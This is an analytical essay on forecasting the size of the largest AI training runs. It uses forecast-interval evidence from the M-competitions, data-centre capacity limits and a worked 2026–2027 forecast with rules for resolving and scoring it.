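*Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* (Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues, 1987) covered the 1,001 series of the first competition. The share of observations outside the intervals was close to the theoretical figure for the data used to fit the models, but much higher for the forecasts. This was true for most series, horizons and methods. An earlier check of 111 of these series used ARMA models, which predict each value from previous values and errors. The models' 95% intervals contained only about 80% of later observations.

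The fourth competition, M4, asked for intervals as well as point forecasts. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) compared 61 methods on 100,000 series. Participants had to forecast 23,000 yearly series six years ahead, 24,000 quarterly series eight quarters ahead, and 48,000 monthly series 18 months ahead.

The M4 competition's organisers ranked intervals by a score that adds the interval's width to a penalty for misses, because scoring by coverage alone would let participants game the test by making some intervals enormous and others tiny. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance between the outcome and the nearest end of the interval. The score also adjusts for how much each series usually moves, and a lower score is better. MOFC's *M4 competition* page reports that the organisers also published how far each method's coverage was from 95%.

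The two methods with the best point forecasts had "an amazing success" in specifying the 95% intervals correctly, according to the organisers' initial report on the results, *The M4 Competition* (2018). The winner combined statistical methods with machine learning. The second-placed team used machine learning to weight eight methods for its point forecasts, but used a much simpler method for its intervals. *The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2019) explains that the team averaged the upper and lower bounds from three basic methods, one of which assumes that the next value will equal the last.

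Another simple approach, described in *A Simple Combination of Univariate Models* (Petropoulos and Svetunkov, 2020), came sixth for intervals. It used the median of the upper bounds from four standard models and the median of their lower bounds, so that one badly mistaken model could not distort the result.

Castle and colleagues submitted 90% intervals whose overall coverage was within 0.7 percentage points of the target. Coverage was off by 1.3 points for yearly series and by nearly 5 for hourly ones. After the competition, they derived a new formula for 95% intervals, which brought coverage within 0.2 points of the target for yearly series and 0.5 overall. The later result is less impressive as a forecast because the outcomes were already public, although they chose how much to widen the intervals using only the original training data.

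| Intervals | Test data | Stated | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | held-back samples | 95% | 71–87% |
| ARMA models | 111 series, first M-competition | 95% | about 80% |
| Castle and colleagues, as submitted | 100,000 series, M4 | 90% | within 0.7 points of 90% |
| Castle and colleagues, revised afterwards | 100,000 series, M4 | 95% | within 0.5 points of 95% |

These successes were not typical of the competition. According to a second-hand summary in Packt's *Conformal prediction for time series and forecasting*, Yael Grushka-Cockayne and Victor Jose examined 20 sets of M4 intervals and concluded that the intervals did not estimate uncertainty accurately.

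### What this means for one short series

M4 shows that intervals can have the right coverage on average across thousands of series, but this doesn't mean that a forecaster can achieve that coverage for a single trend line fitted to five AI models.

The good M4 methods used information that a forecaster fitting such a line lacks. Castle and colleagues decided how much to widen their intervals by withholding the last few values of each training series, forecasting them, and counting the misses. With tens of thousands of series, this produces a reliable correction. With five points, a forecaster who withholds two has only three left to fit the line and two forecasts to check. Even the shortest yearly series in M4 had 13 observations, all of which participants could treat as known, whereas the newest points on an AI chart are often outsiders' guesses.

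Good average coverage also hides differences between series. If 5% of series break suddenly, a method's 95% intervals can miss all of those, cover the other 95%, and still have perfect overall coverage. For someone forecasting one of the broken series, the interval fails completely, perhaps for several years in a row.

The record is also too short to check the intervals' coverage. Suppose a forecaster publishes a 95% interval every year for five years and misses are independent. Correct intervals would have a 23% chance of missing at least once, while intervals with only 80% coverage would still have a 33% chance of never missing.

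The M4 results could also overstate how often intervals for AI trends miss. The organisers hid the names and dates of the series, so participants couldn't use subject knowledge. A forecaster of training compute can follow chip orders and data-centre construction, which may warn of a change. But a line through past model sizes uses none of this information, and four of Chatfield's five causes apply to it. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts of technology costs, which are closer to AI trends than most M4 series, also had larger errors than independent shocks would produce. The coverage figures of 71% to 87% are therefore a reasonable warning that intervals for model sizes may be too narrow, but they are not an estimate of those intervals' coverage.

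### What a possible trend break does to the interval

An interval can allow for a trend break if the forecaster assigns a probability to one. Suppose next year's outcome is normally distributed around the forecast, with a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM if the trend continues and 1 OOM if it breaks. The forecaster then mixes the two distributions, weighting each by its probability.

To find the 95% interval, let c be its half-width in OOM and p the chance of a break. The total chance of a miss has to be 5%:

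(1 − p) × P(miss by more than c if the trend continues) + p × P(miss by more than c if it breaks) = 0.05

For the 80% interval, the right-hand side is 0.20. The table gives the solutions as factors above and below the forecast. The last two columns show the real coverage of the original intervals, which ignore the chance of a break.

| Chance of a break within the year | 80% interval | 95% interval | Real coverage of the original 80% interval | Real coverage of the original 95% interval |
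|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4 | 3.9 | 80% | 95% |
| 10% | 2.7 | 6.2 | 75% | 90% |
| 20% | 3.2 | 14 | 70% | 85% |

Allowing for a 20% chance of a break in the trend barely changes the 80% interval but widens the 95% interval enormously. An 80% interval can miss one time in five, so it can leave out many of the outcomes that follow a break. A 95% interval can miss only one time in twenty, so it has to contain about three quarters of those outcomes, and its width depends almost entirely on how bad breaks can be.

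This is also the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody knows the right spread after a break. If the spread is 0.5 OOM instead of 1, the 95% factors fall to 4.4 for a 10% chance of a break and 4.9 for a 20% chance. Past breaks suggest that 1 OOM is possible but on the high side for a single year. When growth in large-scale models slowed after 2017, the old trend line became too high by about 0.8 OOM per year, so a break halfway through a year would have made it about 0.4 OOM too high by the end of that year. But AlphaGo Master exceeded the previous record by 1.3 OOM.

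A break is more likely over two years than over one. A yearly chance of 10% becomes 19%, close to the last row of the table. A yearly chance of 20% becomes 36%, which widens the 80% interval to a factor of 4.6 and the 95% interval to a factor of 30. Both factors are too low, because they are calculated as if the two distributions were no wider at two years than at one.

### How often have the trends broken?

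The range of 10–20% a year is roughly in line with the record since 2010, if one accepts the breaks that analysts have proposed.

| Trend | Approximate date | Proposed change | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | late 2015 | a separate class of much larger models appears | Sevilla and colleagues |
| Training compute | 2018 | growth at the frontier slows | Sevilla and colleagues; Epoch AI |
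| Training compute | mid-2020 | growth in the largest language models slows | Epoch AI |
| Parameter count | 2018 | growth rises from 0.1 to 0.9 OOM a year | Villalobos and colleagues |
| Parameter count | 2020 | the models above the "parameter gap" show no trend | Villalobos and colleagues |
| Parameter count | 2023 | the leading models become smaller | Erdil |

Each trend broke three times in the 17 years from 2010 to 2026, a rate of about 18% a year. But readers could count the breaks differently. The 2020 break in compute applies only to language models, and without it the rate for compute is 12% a year. If the renewed growth of open-weight models since the end of 2024 counts as another break, the rate for parameters is 24%.

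Three events are also a very small sample. If breaks arrive at random at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about one break every 27 years to one every two years, so the yearly chance of a break could be anywhere from about 4% to 40%.

Analysts found all six breaks in hindsight, and some, such as the slowdown in large models, may only be noise. The count could also be too low, because recent breaks take time to show up. Nobody can yet tell whether the flat compute record since July 2025 is a break.

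### Intervals that people choose themselves

Many forecasts of model size come with a range that somebody chose by judgement. Chatfield reports that such intervals are generally too narrow as well, because people are overconfident about their forecasts. He quotes a 1996 review by George Wright, Michael Lawrence and Fred Collopy, which called the evidence on the accuracy and calibration of these intervals "not very encouraging". (A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time.)

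It is hard to test whether forecasts of training compute are well calibrated because few of them have clear outcomes. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question about a run of 10²⁷ FLOP can't be scored as a "no" until June 2027. Even then, one outcome will show little about the forecasters' calibration. If someone gives a probability of 70% and the event happens, the right probability could still have been 50% or 90%.

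A fair test of intervals needs many separate outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% intervals for ten independent quantities, but only 70% of the forecaster's intervals contain the outcome in the long run. There is still a 15% chance that at least nine of the ten will contain it. Forecasts of the largest training run in successive years are not even independent, since one change in the trend can make all of them wrong.

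Secrecy about model sizes makes the problem worse, because forecasters whose intervals for 2026 were too narrow may never find out, and so have no reason to make the next ones wider.

### The case for narrower intervals

An interval can be too wide to be useful. A factor of 14 either way means the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom. A data-centre planner can't build for both ends, and a regulator can't choose a threshold that suits both. Chatfield acknowledged that realistic 95% intervals may be so wide that they show little except that the future is very uncertain. Clive Granger suggested using 50% intervals instead because outliers and wrong assumptions affect them less, but Chatfield disliked a range that misses half the time. He preferred 90% or perhaps 80%, with a plain statement that the calculation assumes the future will be like the past.

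The calculation with a trend break supports this preference. A planner can work with an 80% interval of a factor of 3, and its width depends much less on guesses about rare events. But the planner still needs to know that one outcome in five will fall outside it and that some of those misses could be very large.

Some simple extrapolations have also been much more accurate than the wide intervals imply. Extrapolating at Epoch AI's recommended growth rate of four to five times a year came close to both Grok 3 and Grok 4. These two successes are weak evidence for a narrow interval, because intervals with only 80% coverage would contain both outcomes 64% of the time if misses were independent.

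The M4 scoring rule penalizes intervals for both width and misses, so lower scores are better. With widths measured in OOM, if the trend can't break, the interval with a factor of 3.9 has an expected score of 1.4 and the one with a factor of 14 has 2.3. With a 20% chance of a break, the narrow interval's expected score is 4.1 and the wide one's is 3.3. The wide interval is the better of the two once the chance of a break exceeds about 10%, assuming a spread of 1 OOM after a break and the M4 penalty for misses. A planner who can easily correct a wrong forecast might reasonably use a smaller penalty and keep the narrow interval.

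## What improves a one-year forecast?

A forecaster needs more than past model sizes to justify a narrow interval. Before a company trains a very large model, it has to raise money, buy chips and find a data centre to hold them, and outsiders can often see some of this a year or more in advance. Forecasts based on such causes have a mixed record, and the best-known early one shows both their strengths and their limits.

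### Carey's cost argument

Two months after OpenAI published its trend, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out how long anyone could afford it. He used a doubling time of 3.5 months, which makes the largest experiment ten times bigger in slightly less than a year. The price of computation was falling far more slowly, by a factor of ten every 4 to 12 years. By his calculation, the cost of the largest experiment was therefore rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (A slip in his conversion makes these times slightly too long, but the argument survives it.)

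Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million. Amazon and Google each spent roughly $20 billion a year on research and development, so he took $20 billion as the most a company could spend on one experiment. The trend would reach that in 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the share it spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak, and the trend would reach that in five to six years. Specialised chips that made computation a thousand times cheaper would extend the trend by another three or four years. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years, and stressed that it might stop sooner.

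The trend did stop sooner, but lack of money wasn't the reason. Growth had already slowed by 2018, and Epoch AI estimates that the cluster that trained Grok 3 in early 2025 cost about $4 billion. Seven years earlier, Carey had thought a company could afford five times that. He was still closer than OpenAI's Greg Brockman, whose prediction he had called bold. Brockman had told a congressional hearing that he expected the trend to continue for five years on proven hardware.

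But his argument would not have improved a one-year forecast. In July 2018 he argued that the 3.5-month doubling could continue until about the start of 2022, so his forecast for July 2019 would have been the same as one made by extending the trend line. A limit changes a one-year forecast only if the trend would reach it within the year.

### What compute growth consists of

Training compute is the product of four quantities:

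C = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × training time

Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of three of these components for the models with the most training compute since 2018. The ranges in the table run from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The last column shows how much lower a one-year forecast would be if a given component stopped growing.

| Component | Growth per year | Range | Effect of a stop on a one-year forecast |
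|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | −0.23 OOM |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | −0.18 OOM |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | −0.15 OOM |

The three rates multiply to 3.6-fold a year, somewhat less than the 4.2-fold Epoch found for training compute directly, because many models lack data on some components. Utilisation seemed to rise about 1.1-fold a year, but only 22 models had an estimate, and Epoch left it out.

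Of the three, training time has the clearest limit. A developer who wants the best possible model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or start late with better chips and better algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L that ends on that date is worth an amount proportional to:

L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year. Multiplied together, these give a 4.05-fold improvement a year, so g is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or 1.40 a year. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch's central figure. Epoch's 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because the speed of algorithmic progress is uncertain.

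Among 38 of the largest language models since 2020, training time grew 1.4-fold a year. If that trend continues, runs will reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The early end of that interval has passed, so the limit may already apply. If it does, and nothing else changes, yearly growth in compute falls from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. This slowdown matters a great deal by 2030, but it lowers a one-year forecast by only 0.15 OOM, half the scatter of a typical model around the trend. Developers could also cancel it by using more chips.

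The time it takes to obtain computing power may also slow growth. According to Epoch AI, a company can rent a few hundred chips almost at once, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait. Investors want to see returns from one stage before they pay for the next, so longer waits should slow the growth of a company's stock of computing power. Simply extrapolating OpenAI's spending gave a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, and allowing for lead times moved that to about 2035.

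The growth of OpenAI's computing capacity had not slowed by the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), capacity rises from the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI also planned to triple its spending on compute in 2026. The lead-time argument applies to a company's total stock of chips, and Epoch expected that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years if companies used more of their chips for training.

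Lead times are more useful in a one-year forecast for judging what can still change. Within a year, a company can buy more chips or use a larger share of them for one model, but it usually can't plan and build a giant new site, so most of the sites that will matter next year are already visible.

### What the data centres allow

A forecaster who knows how many chips a site holds can use the formula for C to calculate an upper limit on the compute of a training run there. An H100 performs up to about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and large runs typically achieve 30–50% of that peak. In September 2024, xAI's Colossus 1 held the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they would complete 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. Epoch's estimate for Grok 3, which xAI trained there and released five months later, is 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

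Epoch often estimates training compute from hardware in the same way, so the match is not independent evidence. Still, someone who knew about Colossus in 2024 could have expected a training run of roughly this size from xAI, which no extrapolation from xAI's earlier models would have predicted.

Construction data can also correct a trend line before the outcome is known. Epoch AI fitted a line to ten successive records for the computing capacity of a single site, starting in August 2024, and found that the record grew 3.3-fold a year. By the end of September 2027, this line reaches almost 4 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% prediction interval that starts at about 2.8 million. But Epoch had also reviewed the sites under construction, and expected none to be meaningfully larger than xAI's Colossus 2, at 1.1 million, until the second half of 2027. If that is right, the line will be more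 than three times too high, and the actual record will fall below the prediction interval.

Even this projection, from mid-2026, may already be too low. xAI was aiming for about 1.4 million H100 equivalents at Colossus 2, and Epoch's November dashboard listed a site with more than twice the capacity of the summer's record-holder, which had about 700,000. Take 1.5 million as a round figure for the largest site available for most of 2027. At 40% utilisation, it could complete these runs:

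| Length of run | Precision | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 16-bit | 5 × 10²⁷ |
| 8.6 months | 16-bit | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |
| 8.6 months | 8-bit, at twice the speed | 2.7 × 10²⁸ |

The next generation of sites will probably come too late to affect models released in 2027. Google's Goodnight site should reach 2 million H100 equivalents in October, and two sites with more than 3.5 million should follow around the turn of the year. Companies use most of a model's compute months before releasing it. In its study of research spending, Epoch AI matched each period's spending to models released a quarter later.

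These limits have exceptions. A developer can link several campuses for one run, which is uncommon but has worked at a smaller scale, and xAI built Colossus 1 in only 122 days. The larger problem is that a company may use only a fraction of its available capacity for any single model. In December 2025 the largest site in the world was Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which serves Anthropic and held the equivalent of 470,000 H100s. It could have completed a run of 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. According to McCandlish, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, under a sixteenth of that amount. Companies also rent sites to each other. xAI agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, so a forecast based on who owns each data centre would assign that capacity to the wrong company.

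A company's total capacity is therefore useful to know, as well as the capacity of its largest site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced estimates of total capacity for five leading developers. Each estimate combines the capacity used for research, training and serving users.

### The causes need forecasts too

A sceptic can object that splitting compute into causes only replaces one unknown with several. If a forecaster's estimates of the chips, the training time and the utilisation are each typically off by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of 3.3, which is no better than the trend line's scatter. Dean built his *AI 2027* forecasts this way, and they have so far been three and eight times the published estimates.

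The causal model behind Epoch AI's 2025 forecast of model counts illustrates how hard it is to improve on a trend by modeling its causes. Investment was by far the most uncertain input for the size of the largest run. The hardware for the largest run in 2030 cost $30 billion in the conservative scenario and $1 trillion in the aggressive one. For the median scenario, Epoch derived the growth of investment from the past growth of training compute so that the model would reproduce the compute trend, which made the median equivalent to extrapolating that trend. The back-test did not show that modeling the causes helped either, because it extrapolated the compute trend directly instead of forecasting investment and the other inputs.

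Epoch's assumptions about training time also differ between studies. The model-count forecast started with 100-day runs and lengthened them by about 13% a year in the median case, while the study of the nine-month limit used 40% a year. These growth rates differ by a factor of only 1.24 over one year, but the difference compounds over longer forecasts.

A cause of model size improves a forecast when it is easier to observe or predict than model size itself. Investment in 2030 is hard to predict because it depends on decisions that nobody has made. A one-year forecast has much less of this problem, because the largest data centre of early 2027 already exists and satellites can photograph it. Its capacity sets an upper limit on model size. The share of that capacity a company will give to one model is no easier to observe or predict than model size, and only inside information would help much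 with estimating it.

### A worked forecast

A forecaster can reasonably start with the statistical range and then use the causes to correct it. The table shows the largest training run in Epoch AI's database at the end of each year from 2020 to 2025.

| Year-end | Record-holder | Training compute (FLOP) | log₁₀ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 23.49 | – |
| 2021 | FLAN 137B | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 24.30 | 0.81 |
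| 2022 | Minerva | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 24.43 | 0.13 |
| 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 25.70 | 1.27 |
| 2024 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 25.70 | 0.00 |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 26.70 | 1.00 |

The average change is 0.64 OOM, or 4.4-fold growth a year. The standard deviation of the changes is 0.55 OOM, nearly as large as the average. Adding one average change to Grok 4's value gives a median forecast of 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the end of 2026.

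The half-width of an 80% interval under the random-walk formula is the standard deviation times √(1 + 1/5), or 1.10, times 1.53, the t multiplier for four degrees of freedom. This gives 0.93 orders of magnitude, a factor of 8.5 in either direction, so the interval runs from 2.6 × 10²⁶ to 1.9 × 10²⁸.

About 17% of the forecast's probability lies below the current record, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but a record can't fall. The simplest fix is to treat that 17% as the chance that the record stays the same, which is close to the table's rate of one flat year in five. The 80% range then runs from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 37 times that.

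The central forecast doesn't depend much on the starting year. Starting at the end of any year from 2016 to 2021 gives average growth between 3.5-fold and 4.8-fold. The width of the forecast range depends more on single entries. If Epoch had no entry for FLAN, the 2021 record would be Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan at 10²⁴ FLOP. The median would stay the same, since only the first and last values affect it, but the width would fall from a factor of 8.5 to 6.9.

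A range based on the growth rate alone is much narrower than the random walk's. Starting from Grok 4, Epoch AI's interval of four- to sixfold growth a year gives 2 to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the end of 2026. The random walk's median falls inside that range, so the two methods give similar best guesses and differ only in their margins of error. The published record was still 5 × 10²⁶ in December 2026, well below the growth-rate range and at the very bottom of the random walk's.

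### Moving it to 2027 and adjusting it

To forecast the end of 2027, a forecaster first has to decide how to treat 2026. If 2026 is treated as a year in which the record did not grow, the series has one more change, of zero, and the forecast is one year ahead. If it is treated as a year with no data, the last known value is from 2025 and the forecast is two years ahead.

| Quantile for the end of 2027 | 2026 counted as flat (FLOP) | 2026 counted as missing (FLOP) | Adjusted for the causes (FLOP) |
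|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 × 10²⁶ (no new record) | 5 × 10²⁶ (no new record) | 5 × 10²⁶ (no new record) |
| 25% | 6.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.0 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ (no new record) |
| 50% | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | 9.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |
| 75% | 4.7 × 10²⁷ | 4.6 × 10²⁸ | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| 90% | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 2.5 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10²⁷ |

The medians differ by a factor of 5.6, although the data and the formula are the same. Both treatments of 2026 are valid. The first suits a forecast of the largest published estimate, which did stay flat, and the second suits a forecast of the largest run anyone has carried out, including secret ones.

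Data centre capacity rules out much of the second forecast. More than a quarter of its probability lies above 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and a training run of that size would take the whole of the largest site almost nine months in 8-bit arithmetic. Capacity limits the first forecast less, because its 90% quantile is only 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, though a run of that size would still take the same site 8.6 months at 16-bit precision.

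The last column shows one possible adjustment of the first forecast, based partly on judgement. The formula gives a 21% chance that the published record won't move in 2027. A forecaster might raise this to 35%, because Epoch's table lacks estimates for the newest models and companies can now improve models without larger runs. If a new record appears, fivefold growth would put it at 2.5 × 10²⁷, and an 80% range of 10²⁷ to 6 × 10²⁷ seems reasonable. A run at the upper end would take the largest site about four months. The column combines this range with the 35% chance of no new record.

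If training time stopped growing, a one-year forecast would change little. Its central value would fall by at most 0.15 orders of magnitude, which is less than the uncertainty that comes from not knowing whether anyone will publish an estimate.

Adjusting for these causes mostly lowers the top of the range. The 90% quantile falls to less than half of the formula's, while the median barely changes. A forecaster who thinks companies will link several sites should leave more probability above 5 × 10²⁷, and one with good evidence that a large run is under way should lower the 35%.

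### Stating the forecast

Someone should be able to score the forecast without asking its author what it meant. A workable definition for the example would be "the largest total training compute of any model released by 31 December 2027, including reinforcement learning, according to the central estimate in Epoch AI's database on 1 April 2028". A forecast of "frontier model size" doesn't specify the quantity, the deadline or the source of the estimate. Even "frontier" is ambiguous, since Epoch AI uses it for any model among the ten largest at release, not only the largest.

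The three-month gap leaves time for late estimates. Epoch aims to add major models within two weeks of release, but its charts show only models with a size estimate, so a released model can be missing from them. The forecaster should also save a copy of the database on the resolution date, because Epoch's estimates can change. The estimate for AlphaGo Zero changed by a factor of about 200 from OpenAI's original figure.

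The rule for undisclosed models matters most, and there are three obvious choices. The organisers can resolve the question to the old record if nobody publishes a higher estimate, which is clear but makes the question partly about secrecy. They can cancel the question when the evidence is poor, but that is unfair to forecasts of no growth, which would rarely get credit because a larger published run would always count while an apparent year without growth could always be cancelled. Or they can score the forecast on schedule and again two years later, when more information may be public. This last option takes the most work and is probably the best, provided the forecaster commits to it in advance.

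The rule should also specify which kinds of estimate count. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI sometimes infers training compute from benchmark scores. If better algorithms raised those scores, the estimate can be too high. Epoch's confidence labels help in deciding which estimates to count. According to Epoch AI's guide, the true value has a 90% probability of being within a factor of ten of a "Likely" estimate. If errors in the logarithm are normally distributed, their standard deviation is 0.61 OOM, as large as the standard error of the one-year forecast above, so a single outcome with that label is very weak evidence of who forecast well.

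Publishing several quantiles is better than publishing a median with "large uncertainty" attached. Five quantiles are enough for most purposes, if the forecast also includes the probability that the record won't move and the probability of passing each legal threshold that readers care about. The adjusted forecast, for example, gives a chance of just under 60% that the published record reaches 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2027.

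### Scoring it

Forecasters should measure errors on a logarithmic scale, so that a forecast ten times too high counts the same as one ten times too low. Measuring errors in raw FLOP would favor low guesses, because an underestimate can be off by at most the actual value, while an overestimate can be off by any amount.

The median's score is its distance from the outcome in orders of magnitude. For a quantile with probability p, the usual penalty is p times the distance if the outcome is above it and (1 − p) times the distance if below. A 95% quantile that is too low therefore gets 19 times the penalty of one that is too high by the same distance.

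The two ranges for the end of 2026, each with a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile, illustrate this. If the record is still 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the penalties add up to 0.42 for the random-walk forecast and 0.96 for the narrower range, which is based on the growth rate alone. If someone has completed a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the totals are 0.13 and 0.01. The narrower range loses much more when it is wrong than it gains when it is right. If these were the only two possible outcomes, it would need to be right more than about 82% of the time to have the lower average penalty.

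A forecast's score means little without a baseline, and two are easy to produce. One is that the record won't change, and the other is that it will grow at a constant rate, say fivefold a year. Over the five year-ends from 2021 to 2025, the no-growth forecast missed by 0.64 OOM on average and the fivefold forecast by 0.45. If 2026 is included and counted as flat, the averages are 0.53 and 0.49. The fivefold forecast also had the benefit of hindsight, because Epoch estimated that rate partly from these same models. Assuming constant growth has therefore been only slightly better than assuming no growth, for forecasts made one year ahead and judged on a fixed date.

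For 2026 alone, the ranking of the forecasts depends on what the companies have not disclosed. On published estimates, the no-growth forecast has an error of zero, the random walk's median is off by 0.64 orders of magnitude, and fivefold growth is off by 0.70. If a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP were disclosed, fivefold growth would rank first with an error of 0.08, followed by the random walk's median at 0.14 and no growth at 0.78.

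With only one outcome a year, it takes a long time to tell a good method from a lucky one. A forecaster can learn faster by also forecasting the largest training run at each leading developer and the capacity of the largest data centre. These outcomes are related, so five of them provide less evidence than five independent ones would. Data-centre capacity is also easier for outsiders to check than training compute. If the capacity forecast is right but the training-run forecasts are wrong, the forecaster knows the error came from the step between capacity and training compute.
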